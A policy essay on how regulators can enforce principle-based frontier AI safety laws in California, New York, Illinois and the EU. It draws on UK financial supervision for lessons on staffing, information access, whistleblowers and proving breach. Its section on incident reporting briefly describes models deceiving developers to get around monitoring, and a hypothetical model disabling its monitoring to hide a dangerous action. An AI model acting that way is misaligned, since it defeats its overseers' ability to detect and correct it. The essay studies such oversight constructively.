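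Whether early trust holds depends on how much firms value their future relationship with the regulator. Suppose a firm gains 10 by breaking a promise, then loses 3 a year because the regulator inspects it more closely. If the regulator is certain to notice, breaking the promise benefits the firm only if it looks no more than three years ahead. If the regulator would notice only half the time, the firm comes out ahead on average even if it looks six years ahead. Nursing homes expect to deal with inspectors indefinitely, but an AI company that thinks the next two years will decide which developer leads the industry may care much less about its reputation with a state agency. Withdrawing trust after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent the harm.

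The regulator also needs moderate sanctions. Scott calls a regime with only warnings and drastic penalties a "broken pyramid", because firms know the regulator will rarely use the drastic ones. Irish consumer law avoids this with compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments, all short of prosecution. SB 53 provides no formal step between doing nothing and suing for a civil penalty. California's Attorney General could still issue informal warnings or publicize poor conduct, and Scott notes that some British public bodies without formal sanctions used publicity.

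### How much of "trust but verify" has California built?

Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" in arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. The missile treaty he signed in 1987 let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases. California's version has no inspectors. In the Carnegie guide, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify what they claim. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended several ways to do the verifying, and the law includes some of them:

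| Recommended in 2025 | What SB 53 provides | What SB 53 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Published frameworks and model reports | A required level of detail |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection from retaliation, with a right to sue | Many employees whose work does not involve safety risks |
| Reports of harmful events | Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Power for that office to order changes |
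| Third-party evaluation | A duty to describe any use of outside assessors | A duty to use them, and legal protection for independent testers |

California has therefore built much more capacity to receive information than to check it. Whistleblowers are the main exception because they can contradict their employer from inside, but they risk their careers by doing so. The state's newer laws on auditors and verification organizations could provide some of the missing checks. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

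### Do developers have reason to trust enforcers?

A developer that wants to be candid has to consider everyone who might use what it discloses. If a company tells New York's new office that it is unsure whether its tests are adequate, the Attorney General might later quote that admission in a lawsuit. British firms had the same fear about the FSA's enforcement division, but the FSA controlled both supervision and enforcement and could coordinate them. A US developer also has to deal with several states, whose laws Congress could still displace, and an agreement with one authority doesn't bind the others.

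The European AI Office, which supervises developers, can make more credible promises because it is part of the Commission, which can also fine them. When the Code of Practice began, the Commission offered some provisional trust by saying that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. But companies also have a reason to be guarded, since the body they confide in may punish them.

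GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* analyses 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that the companies have sometimes delayed new models in Europe or not released them there at all. Companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons, so a delay doesn't prove that they distrust regulators.

Enforcers can address this without new legislation. Lawyers have long objected that responsive regulation treats similar breaches differently depending on the firm's attitude. In response, Scott argues that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and practices, as many British agencies agreed to do in 1998. New York's office and its Attorney General could jointly state, before the law takes effect in January 2027, how they will treat problems developers report voluntarily.

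## What expertise and staff does judgment-based enforcement need?

When a developer admits that one of its tests is weak, somebody in government has to decide whether the weakness matters. Under a principle, the supervisor must judge whether each firm's own method is good enough, whereas an official enforcing a detailed rule only has to compare the firm's conduct with the text, because whoever drafted the rule has already done most of the thinking.

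Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar and economist, argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than principles but less to apply. Suppose a detailed rule on testing models for biological weapons risk takes officials 30 months of work to write, while a principle takes two. Checking a model then takes one month under the rule and five under the principle. The principle saves 28 months at the start but takes four extra months per model, so the rule takes less work overall once officials have checked more than seven models. If the rule goes out of date after five, officials have to rewrite it before it has saved them any work.

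Principles therefore make economic sense for an industry with few firms and fast-changing products, but only if the government later pays for the judgment needed to enforce them. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce and urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly.

### What a supervisor has to do

Imagine that a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that gives "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. It tests a new model, decides that the help is not significant, and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. A supervisor who wants to know whether that was good enough has five tasks:

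| Task | In this case | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Read the framework | Work out what the company promised to test and which result would trigger the safeguards | Legal interpretation, knowledge of safety practice |
| Test its assumptions | Check whether the testers gave the model enough time, tools and skilled prompting | Machine learning, biology |
| Compare firms | Find out whether other developers would have called the same result significant | Statistics, familiarity with several companies' tests |
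| Challenge management | Ask the executives who approved the release what result would have made them delay it | Experience of large companies, confidence |
| Defend the judgment | Explain to a court, perhaps years later, why the decision was unreasonable at the time | Litigation, record-keeping, expert testimony |

Testing the assumptions is probably the hardest task to staff. A safe model and a dangerous one that was badly tested can get the same low score, and an official who only reads the company's report may not be able to tell them apart. An engineer with access to the model could try better tools or different prompts and see whether the score rises. But the engineer may not know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, so the supervisor needs a biologist too.

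A public body could compare firms better than any developer could, because each company knows its own confidential tests much better than its rivals'. Enforcement, the last task, depends on all the others. If nobody recorded why a test was inadequate, the enforcement lawyers will have to pay an expert to reconstruct the argument.

Few people have more than two or three of these skills, so a workable team for one large developer probably needs at least four or five people. The team could share some specialists with other teams.

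### How many people financial regulators use

Two bodies replaced the FSA in 2013. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. In 2025–26 it had about 5,000 staff for roughly 42,000 firms, and a budget of about £780 million, almost entirely from fees on those firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound, describes its approach as judgment-based. It has more than a thousand staff, or about one for each firm it supervises.

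That is about eight firms per employee at the FCA and about one at the Prudential Regulation Authority. These averages are a poor guide for AI regulation, because both regulators give most of their attention to the largest firms. The Royal Bank of Scotland is a better comparison. According to the FSA's 2011 report on the bank's failure, about half a dozen people supervised it before the crisis, when it was one of the largest banks in the world. By 2011 the team had more than 20 people.

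A frontier developer has a simpler business than a global bank, but its supervisors have no agreed measure of danger comparable to a bank's capital ratio. Half a dozen people per major developer therefore seems low, and 20 would not be excessive.

### What the AI authorities have

The European AI Office has by far the most specialist staff of any authority that can penalize frontier developers. In a 2026 reply to the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit. If the unit had to supervise a dozen developers, it would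 have about three people for each, half the size of the team that supervised the Royal Bank of Scotland before the financial crisis.

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office is adding 38 people. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the Office is seeking 40 contract staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and paralegals, which would bring the total to about 165.

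Many of the AI Office's staff may not work on catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Office also polices AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Its staff must therefore check whether chatbots tell users they are AI and whether companies label deepfakes.

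In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks have since asked the Commission for the same number, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech site expects enforcement to rely mostly on complaints rather than routine checks until the team grows. Supervisors who wait for complaints will find it hard to compare firms because they will see only the cases that someone reported.

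Recruitment has also been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although it had attracted some strong researchers. By August 2026 the office had an adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

California has far fewer staff. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor's 2026–27 proposal for SB 53 included eight positions and $2.2 million for the Attorney General's department, and two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services. The two positions at the Office of Emergency Services were for setting up channels to receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries, a much smaller job than judging what the reports mean.

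In another request in the agenda, the Attorney General's department sought two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for outside consultants for a campaign against illegal online gambling. It expected this team to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight positions would be enough for perhaps three to five cases at a time if the staff did nothing else, which would leave them little time to read frameworks that had not yet caused problems.

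Pay is another constraint. The proposed budgets allow $275,000 to $309,000 per position for salary, benefits and overhead. Leading AI companies have advertised research salaries above $300,000, not counting any shares.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has tried to add technical knowledge to his office, with plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). A bill that would have required such a program (CalMatters, *SB 69*) stalled in committee in August 2025, but Bonta went ahead. His experts may have to deal with many other problems, including sexualized images of real people and chatbots that discuss suicide with teenagers (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). These cases have identifiable victims, so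 they may well take priority over a doubtful test for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The governor said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Officials would need engineers to write that requirement and check that the switch worked.

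The office will have considerable routine work even without new rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that each large developer must send the office a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Six developers could produce 24 summaries a year. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit.

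Illinois has left most of the technical judgment to private auditors, who start work in 2028. Its emergency management agency will still need someone who can recognize a poor audit.

### Where the testers and the enforcers sit

Two governments have built strong technical teams without giving them power over developers. One is the UK, whose AI Security Institute studies dangerous capabilities in advanced models. In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. It has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service pay. According to Transformer, the British government started it with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* credits the institute with hiring, in under three months, people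 who had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier labs.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the Department of Commerce with much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Both bodies test models by agreement with the companies.

| Body | Technical capacity | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Large specialist team | None |
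| US CAISI | Small specialist team | None |
| EU AI Office | Safety unit of about 40, plus outside experts | Can demand information and access, order changes and, through the Commission, impose fines |
| California Attorney General | A few technical specialists planned | Can investigate and sue |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Two SB 53 positions proposed | Receives reports |
| New York's AI office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Can make regulations, with small fines for registration failures |
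| New York Attorney General | New AI unit | Can investigate and sue |
| Illinois agencies | Private auditors from 2028 | The Attorney General can sue |

A good reason to keep testers and enforcers apart is that companies may give a testing body early access because it can't punish them, and they might stop if it passed every bad result to a prosecutor. But separation also means that the people best able to recognize an inadequate test can only advise, and the lawyers who can sue may never hear about the problem.

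The AI Office is the only body in the table that combines serious technical capacity with strong legal powers. Christoph explains that since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary) and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Before using the stronger powers, it can open a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make promises made there legally binding. The same institution can therefore take a case from the first technical doubt to a fine. The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to risks and carry out evaluations, but their occasional help doesn't replace staff who follow one company for years.

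In New York, the office that receives the reports may share them with the Attorney General. The office's own fines are limited to $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information. The two bodies could work well together if they built a joint team, but the law doesn't require them to.

The US federal government has intervened over frontier AI models without a published safety standard. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay another. Expert staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could help officials decide when a model is too dangerous, but developers would still have no legal standard to prepare for.

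### Ways to pay for expertise or borrow it

The simplest way to fund an enforcement office is to charge developers a fee, as New York's office can under the law described in Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. An office of 100 people at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. If six developers split that equally, each would pay $5 million, which is at most 1% of revenue for any company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

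The main objection to funding an office through fees is that it would depend on the firms that pay them. The FCA would lose little income if one of its 42,000 fee-payers left, but an office with six would lose a sixth of its income or have to raise the others' fees. Fees also don't help if civil service rules prevent the office from paying enough to hire good engineers.

A state could fund enforcement from penalties instead, as California partly does for consumer protection. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reports that the state borrowed $280 million from its consumer protection penalty fund over two years. The committee projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million in 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. Penalty income also arrives only after successful cases, so it can't easily pay for the supervision that might have made those cases unnecessary.

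Secondments could bring in current knowledge quickly. An engineer lent by a developer for a year would know how companies run tests and where they tend to cut corners. But the engineer could not fairly judge their own employer, and competitors would object to showing them confidential results. Borrowing staff from universities or the UK institute avoids most of that conflict. Either way, the regulator loses the knowledge when the secondment ends unless permanent officials have worked alongside the visitor.

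Several enforcers could also share one team of evaluators, since developers release the same models everywhere. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save states from collecting the same information separately, though someone would still have to interpret the reports. A shared team's mistakes would affect every state that relied on it. CAISI has the most relevant experience, but it is part of a federal government that has opposed state regulation, so states would be unwise to depend on it alone.

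Licensed outside experts could do much of the checking, and Illinois and California are both moving in that direction. British financial regulators can already make a firm pay for a report by a "skilled person", an independent expert the regulator approves. ARI argues that AI has no comparable market of independent assessors yet. It wants government to do the checking first, approve private assessors as the market develops, and keep the final authority to act if those assessors fail.

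That order makes sense because a regulator that has done the work itself will be better at choosing assessors and noticing when they are too lenient. Private assessors may go easy on the companies that hire them, even if the law bans payment by results, because they want to be hired again.

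## How does an enforcer find out what happens inside a firm?

Auditors and officials can only judge evidence they can see. An official can look at a developer's website to check whether it published a revised framework within 30 days. To check whether the developer adequately tested a model for biological weapons risk, the official needs to know which tests it ran, what the results were, who approved the release and why. That information is in the company's files and its employees' memories.

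Enforcers need more of this inside information for broad duties because those duties concern the quality of a decision. Harm alone is a poor guide to who broke the duty, since luck also affects whether harm occurs. Two developers might release similar models, one after months of testing and the other after an executive overruled the safety team, and the public would see no difference. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could read OpenAI's framework, but only OpenAI had its full test records.

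### What a British supervisor can use

The FSA's Principle 11, which the FCA kept, requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to tell them anything they would reasonably expect to be told. It has no closed list of reportable events, so a firm can't keep quiet about a problem merely because no rule mentions it. In 2010 the FSA fined the London arm of Goldman Sachs £17.5 million, largely because it had not disclosed that American authorities were investigating a mortgage deal and a banker who had since moved to London. The FSA accepted that the firm hadn't intended to hide anything. Some staff knew about the investigation, but the firm's systems did not get the news to the people who dealt with the regulator.

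Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can also require any information or documents it reasonably needs for its work, even if it does not suspect a breach. A separate rule requires firms to keep records good enough for the regulator to monitor their compliance.

If the documents are hard to interpret, the regulator can order a skilled-person review, at the firm's expense, under section 166. It decides what the review covers and can appoint the reviewer itself. The firm must cooperate, and the reviewer can speak to the regulator directly. In 2014 the FCA used this power to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers took more than two years and found widespread inappropriate treatment. The review had worked well as a way of finding out what happened, but the FCA then concluded that it could not discipline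 the bank, mainly because most commercial lending was outside its remit.

### What the AI laws provide

The state channels come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's act. The European channels come from the AI Act and the Code of Practice, which applies only to companies that signed it.

| Channel | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
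|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, to the new AI office | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, to the emergency agency and Attorney General | Without undue delay, to the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No separate summary; model reports under the Code |
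| Records | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Same | Same, plus audit reports until five years after the model's retirement | Technical documentation; ten years under the Code |
| Power to demand documents | None in the act; Attorney General's general subpoena powers | No express power in the act, but the office may add reporting duties | Redacted audit report on request | Documents, information and access to models |
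| Compliance audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | None; the Code usually requires outside model evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff; general labor law for others | General labor law | Special protection for safety staff; general whistleblower law for others | EU whistleblower directive |

### When must a developer report an incident?

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It covers:

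- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last item covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it as an incident unless someone died or was injured as a result. An incident involving OpenAI in 2026 fell below California's threshold. The European Code is stricter about near misses, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure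 and ten for a death.

Deciding whether a model's deception shows "materially increased" risk takes judgment, and the developer decides first. If it concludes that the deception doesn't, it files no report, and an enforcer who might have disagreed won't know the question came up. The reporting duty therefore has the same weakness as the broad duties it is supposed to help enforce.

The deadlines also start at different moments. If engineers see odd behavior on a Monday, and by Wednesday have good reason to believe that a model disabled its monitoring to hide a dangerous action, the report is due on Saturday in New York and Illinois. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a developer could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended three weeks later. It could then report to California more than a month after reporting to the other two states.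 A developer covered by all three laws will probably work to the earliest deadline, so California may get reports sooner once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. All three states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The report can be very short. The states ask for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the acts requires a later report on the cause, although New York's office may consider requiring more information after an incident. The European Code requires signatories to send updates and a final report.

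In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

California does not have to publish any figures on incident reports until its first annual summary is due in January 2027. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will anonymize and combine the reports, which will remove much of the useful detail when there are only a handful of developers. A low count could mean that developers had few incidents, failed to notice some, or decided that some didn't qualify as incidents to report.

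### What happens before release

A developer's staff can use a powerful model for months before the public sees it, so the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could give authorities their earliest warning. The summaries cover "any assessment" the developer has made of catastrophic risk, so a developer that made none would have nothing to summarize. It might, however, violate its own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks. The developer also writes the summaries itself, and the acts don't require it to attach the test results.

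In California, the internal-use summary may not reach the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties. Developers send it to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share incident reports with other state agencies, but it has no matching provision for the summaries and gives the Attorney General no express right to see them. New York's office, by contrast, must consider sending both kinds of document to that state's Attorney General.

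The state laws also require little record-keeping. A developer that blacks out part of a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the full version for five years. This helps an investigator who wants to see what was redacted, but the company doesn't have to record why it thought a test was good enough or what its safety team advised. This information may survive in emails and chat messages, if the company keeps them.

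SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no special power to demand documents, but this gap is less serious because the office can subpoena them under its general investigative powers. Still, a subpoena works best when the office already suspects a breach and knows roughly what to ask for. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and therefore to be limited to fairly egregious cases. The group wants stricter federal legislation, but its reading of the statute on this point is hard to dispute.

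The European AI Office is closer to a British supervisor because it can demand documents and examine models. It can ask questions while a concern is still vague, and the Commission can fine a provider whose answer is incomplete or misleading.

### What will the auditors see?

Illinois will give auditors better access than it gives its own officials. The Illinois General Assembly's act entitles an auditor to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against theft, but strict limits on notes would make it harder for an auditor to defend an unwelcome finding later.

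The Illinois auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the emergency agency and Attorney General. They can request access to the report, but the developer can still redact it. The auditor works for the developer, answers questions fixed by statute, and has no express duty to alert the state, whereas a British skilled person answers questions chosen by the regulator and can tell the regulator about a serious problem at once. However, the Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the material reviewed, so officials should at least be able to spot a superficial audit.

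New York's final AI safety law, the RAISE Act, left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The White House has since obtained a promise of audits that applies nationwide. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published an accord on September 29, 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord set no deadlines at first, but the companies accepted some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January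 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start before the standards are due, and the companies will write those standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball reports that the government announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is fair. After Enron, the United States created a public board to inspect financial audit firms. AI auditing has no equivalent with authority over all six companies.

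State law could make the promise partly enforceable. If a developer wrote the external audit into its safety framework, failing to carry it out would violate SB 53. A materially misleading public claim about what the auditor found could also violate the law. But the accord probably won't replace the Illinois audit. The accord is voluntary, and Illinois will let developers comply through a federal regime only if that regime requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

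### Officials inside the company

A more direct solution is to station government evaluators at AI developers. Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, Transformer reported in December 2026.

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they can walk around, read the logs and attend meetings. An evaluator with similar access to an AI company could watch the safety team argue about a test result before the company has settled on an official explanation. Enforcing a broad duty requires this kind of evidence, which written summaries tend to leave out.

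Placing two evaluators at each of six developers would take only 12 people, although they would need technical help from colleagues elsewhere. Capture is a more serious problem, since evaluators who work in a company's office every day may come to adopt its assumptions. The nuclear commission moves its resident inspectors to another site after several years for this reason. Companies would also worry about leaks, and their staff might have difficult conversations away from the evaluators.

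### Who can safely speak up?

Employees already attend those conversations. SB 53 specifically protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

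The remedies are fairly strong. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy, such as reinstatement, while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a disclosure, and share disclosures with directors and officers every quarter.

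In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late amendments to the bill that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An earlier version had included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks it addressed. Under the final text, an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety falls outside the special protection, even though they may be the first to notice a skipped test.

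SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. The engineer could therefore tell the Attorney General, with protection, that the company had broken its framework, and the general law has similar rules on the burden of proof. This protection works well for violations but is weaker for dangers that break no law, and SB 53 leaves room for many of those because developers write their own standards. If a company follows a weak framework and releases a dangerous model, a safety researcher who reports the danger is protected, but an engineer who reports it may not be.

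New York's statute has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law partly makes up for this. It covers former employees and many independent contractors as well as current staff, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. In that respect it is broader than the special protection in SB 53. But most employees of the leading American developers work in California, so New York law will rarely help them.

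Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California's lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee but not California's court remedies. It also preserved the state's general Whistleblower Act, which lets employees sue and since 2025 has protected good-faith reports of public danger.

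The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former workers, contractors and shareholders, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. The AI Office also has a channel for anonymous reports. Someone in San Francisco can use it, but if their employer then fires them, they probably can't get their job back under European law.

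### Do insiders reveal wrongdoing?

The best-known evidence is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. No single group could be relied on to detect fraud. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, industry regulators and the media for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for only 7%.

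Employees who revealed fraud usually suffered for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their job change significantly. Financial rewards made employees more likely to come forward. American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government is a major customer and such suits are common, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where these suits were not available.

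The study could include only frauds that someone eventually exposed. In a later paper, *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated that only about a third come to light. They based this estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients suddenly faced much closer scrutiny from new auditors and others.

These figures may not transfer well to AI safety. An employee who finds invented revenue knows that it is wrong, while one who thinks a biological weapons test was too easy may be unsure and may have colleagues who disagree in good faith. But AI researchers can often find another job quickly, and some have already spoken publicly.

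The press has often made inside information about AI companies public. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An enforcer can use such a story to decide which documents to subpoena, but the story will appear after the firm has made its decision, and often after the harm has occurred.

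Fear of losing money can keep AI employees quiet even if they could easily find another job. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticized it. OpenAI apologized and dropped the terms. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it offers no reward for making one. Even if the company obeys every rule against retaliation, a successful report could cost an employee with millions of dollars in company shares a lot of money by lowering their value.

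## How can breach of a vague standard be proved?

An Attorney General who receives a folder of emails from an employee about a badly tested model still has to show four things to win a case: what the standard required when the company acted, that the company could have known this, what the company did, and that its conduct fell short. Under a principle, two sides that agree on every fact can still disagree about what the standard required and whether the company met it.

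Some laws also require fault. Under the FSA's handbook, the regulator had to prove a firm was at fault before disciplining it for breaching a principle, and the EU AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. SB 53's penalty provision for breaking a framework does not mention fault.

### Can a firm obey every rule and still be in breach?

British banks sold millions of payment protection policies, which cover a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower can't work. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, upheld 89% of the complaints about these policies in the year to March 2009. In August 2010 the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, told firms how to assess complaints about past sales and sent them a list of common failings that it linked to its principles and rules.

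The British Bankers' Association asked a court to declare this unlawful. It argued that the FSA had already written detailed rules on selling insurance, so a firm that followed them had met its obligations, and the FSA could not use principles to demand more. The FSA replied that none of those rules prohibited a firm from selling a policy to someone the firm knew could never claim on it.

In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), the High Court ruled for the FSA. Mr Justice Ouseley described the principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The FSA accepted that a principle could not contradict a rule, but the judge held that a principle could require more than a rule did. He also rejected the argument that firms owed no compensation for breaching principles because customers could not sue over them. The ombudsman may consider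 the principles when deciding what is fair and reasonable.

The ruling did not make a breach easy to prove. During the case, the FSA explained that a sale with one of the common failings usually involved a breach, but that firms still had to consider all the circumstances. The judge did not have to decide whether any particular sale was unlawful.

SB 53 has no enforceable general principle in addition to its specific duties, so a developer that follows a weak framework exactly has a defense that the British banks did not have.

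### The danger of hindsight

According to the legal news site Out-Law, the banks also complained that the FSA was applying stricter standards than those in force when they made the sales. The ombudsman's rules were meant to prevent this by referring to good industry practice "at the relevant time".

People judging a past decision find it hard to ignore what happened afterwards. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to take them.

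After an AI catastrophe, everyone would know which test the developer should have run. A fair enforcer would rely on evidence from before the release, such as test results, warnings from staff and methods competitors had published.

Industry practice helps show which precautions a company could have known about and afforded, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade might have been too slow to adopt a new device. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so common practice among them may be just what three or four companies do.

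### Did the company have fair warning?

Under the US Constitution, the government can't punish someone under a law so unclear that they couldn't have known it covered their conduct. Lawyers call this fair notice. The hotel company Wyndham relied on it after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, the hackers obtained the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices but doesn't mention computers. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

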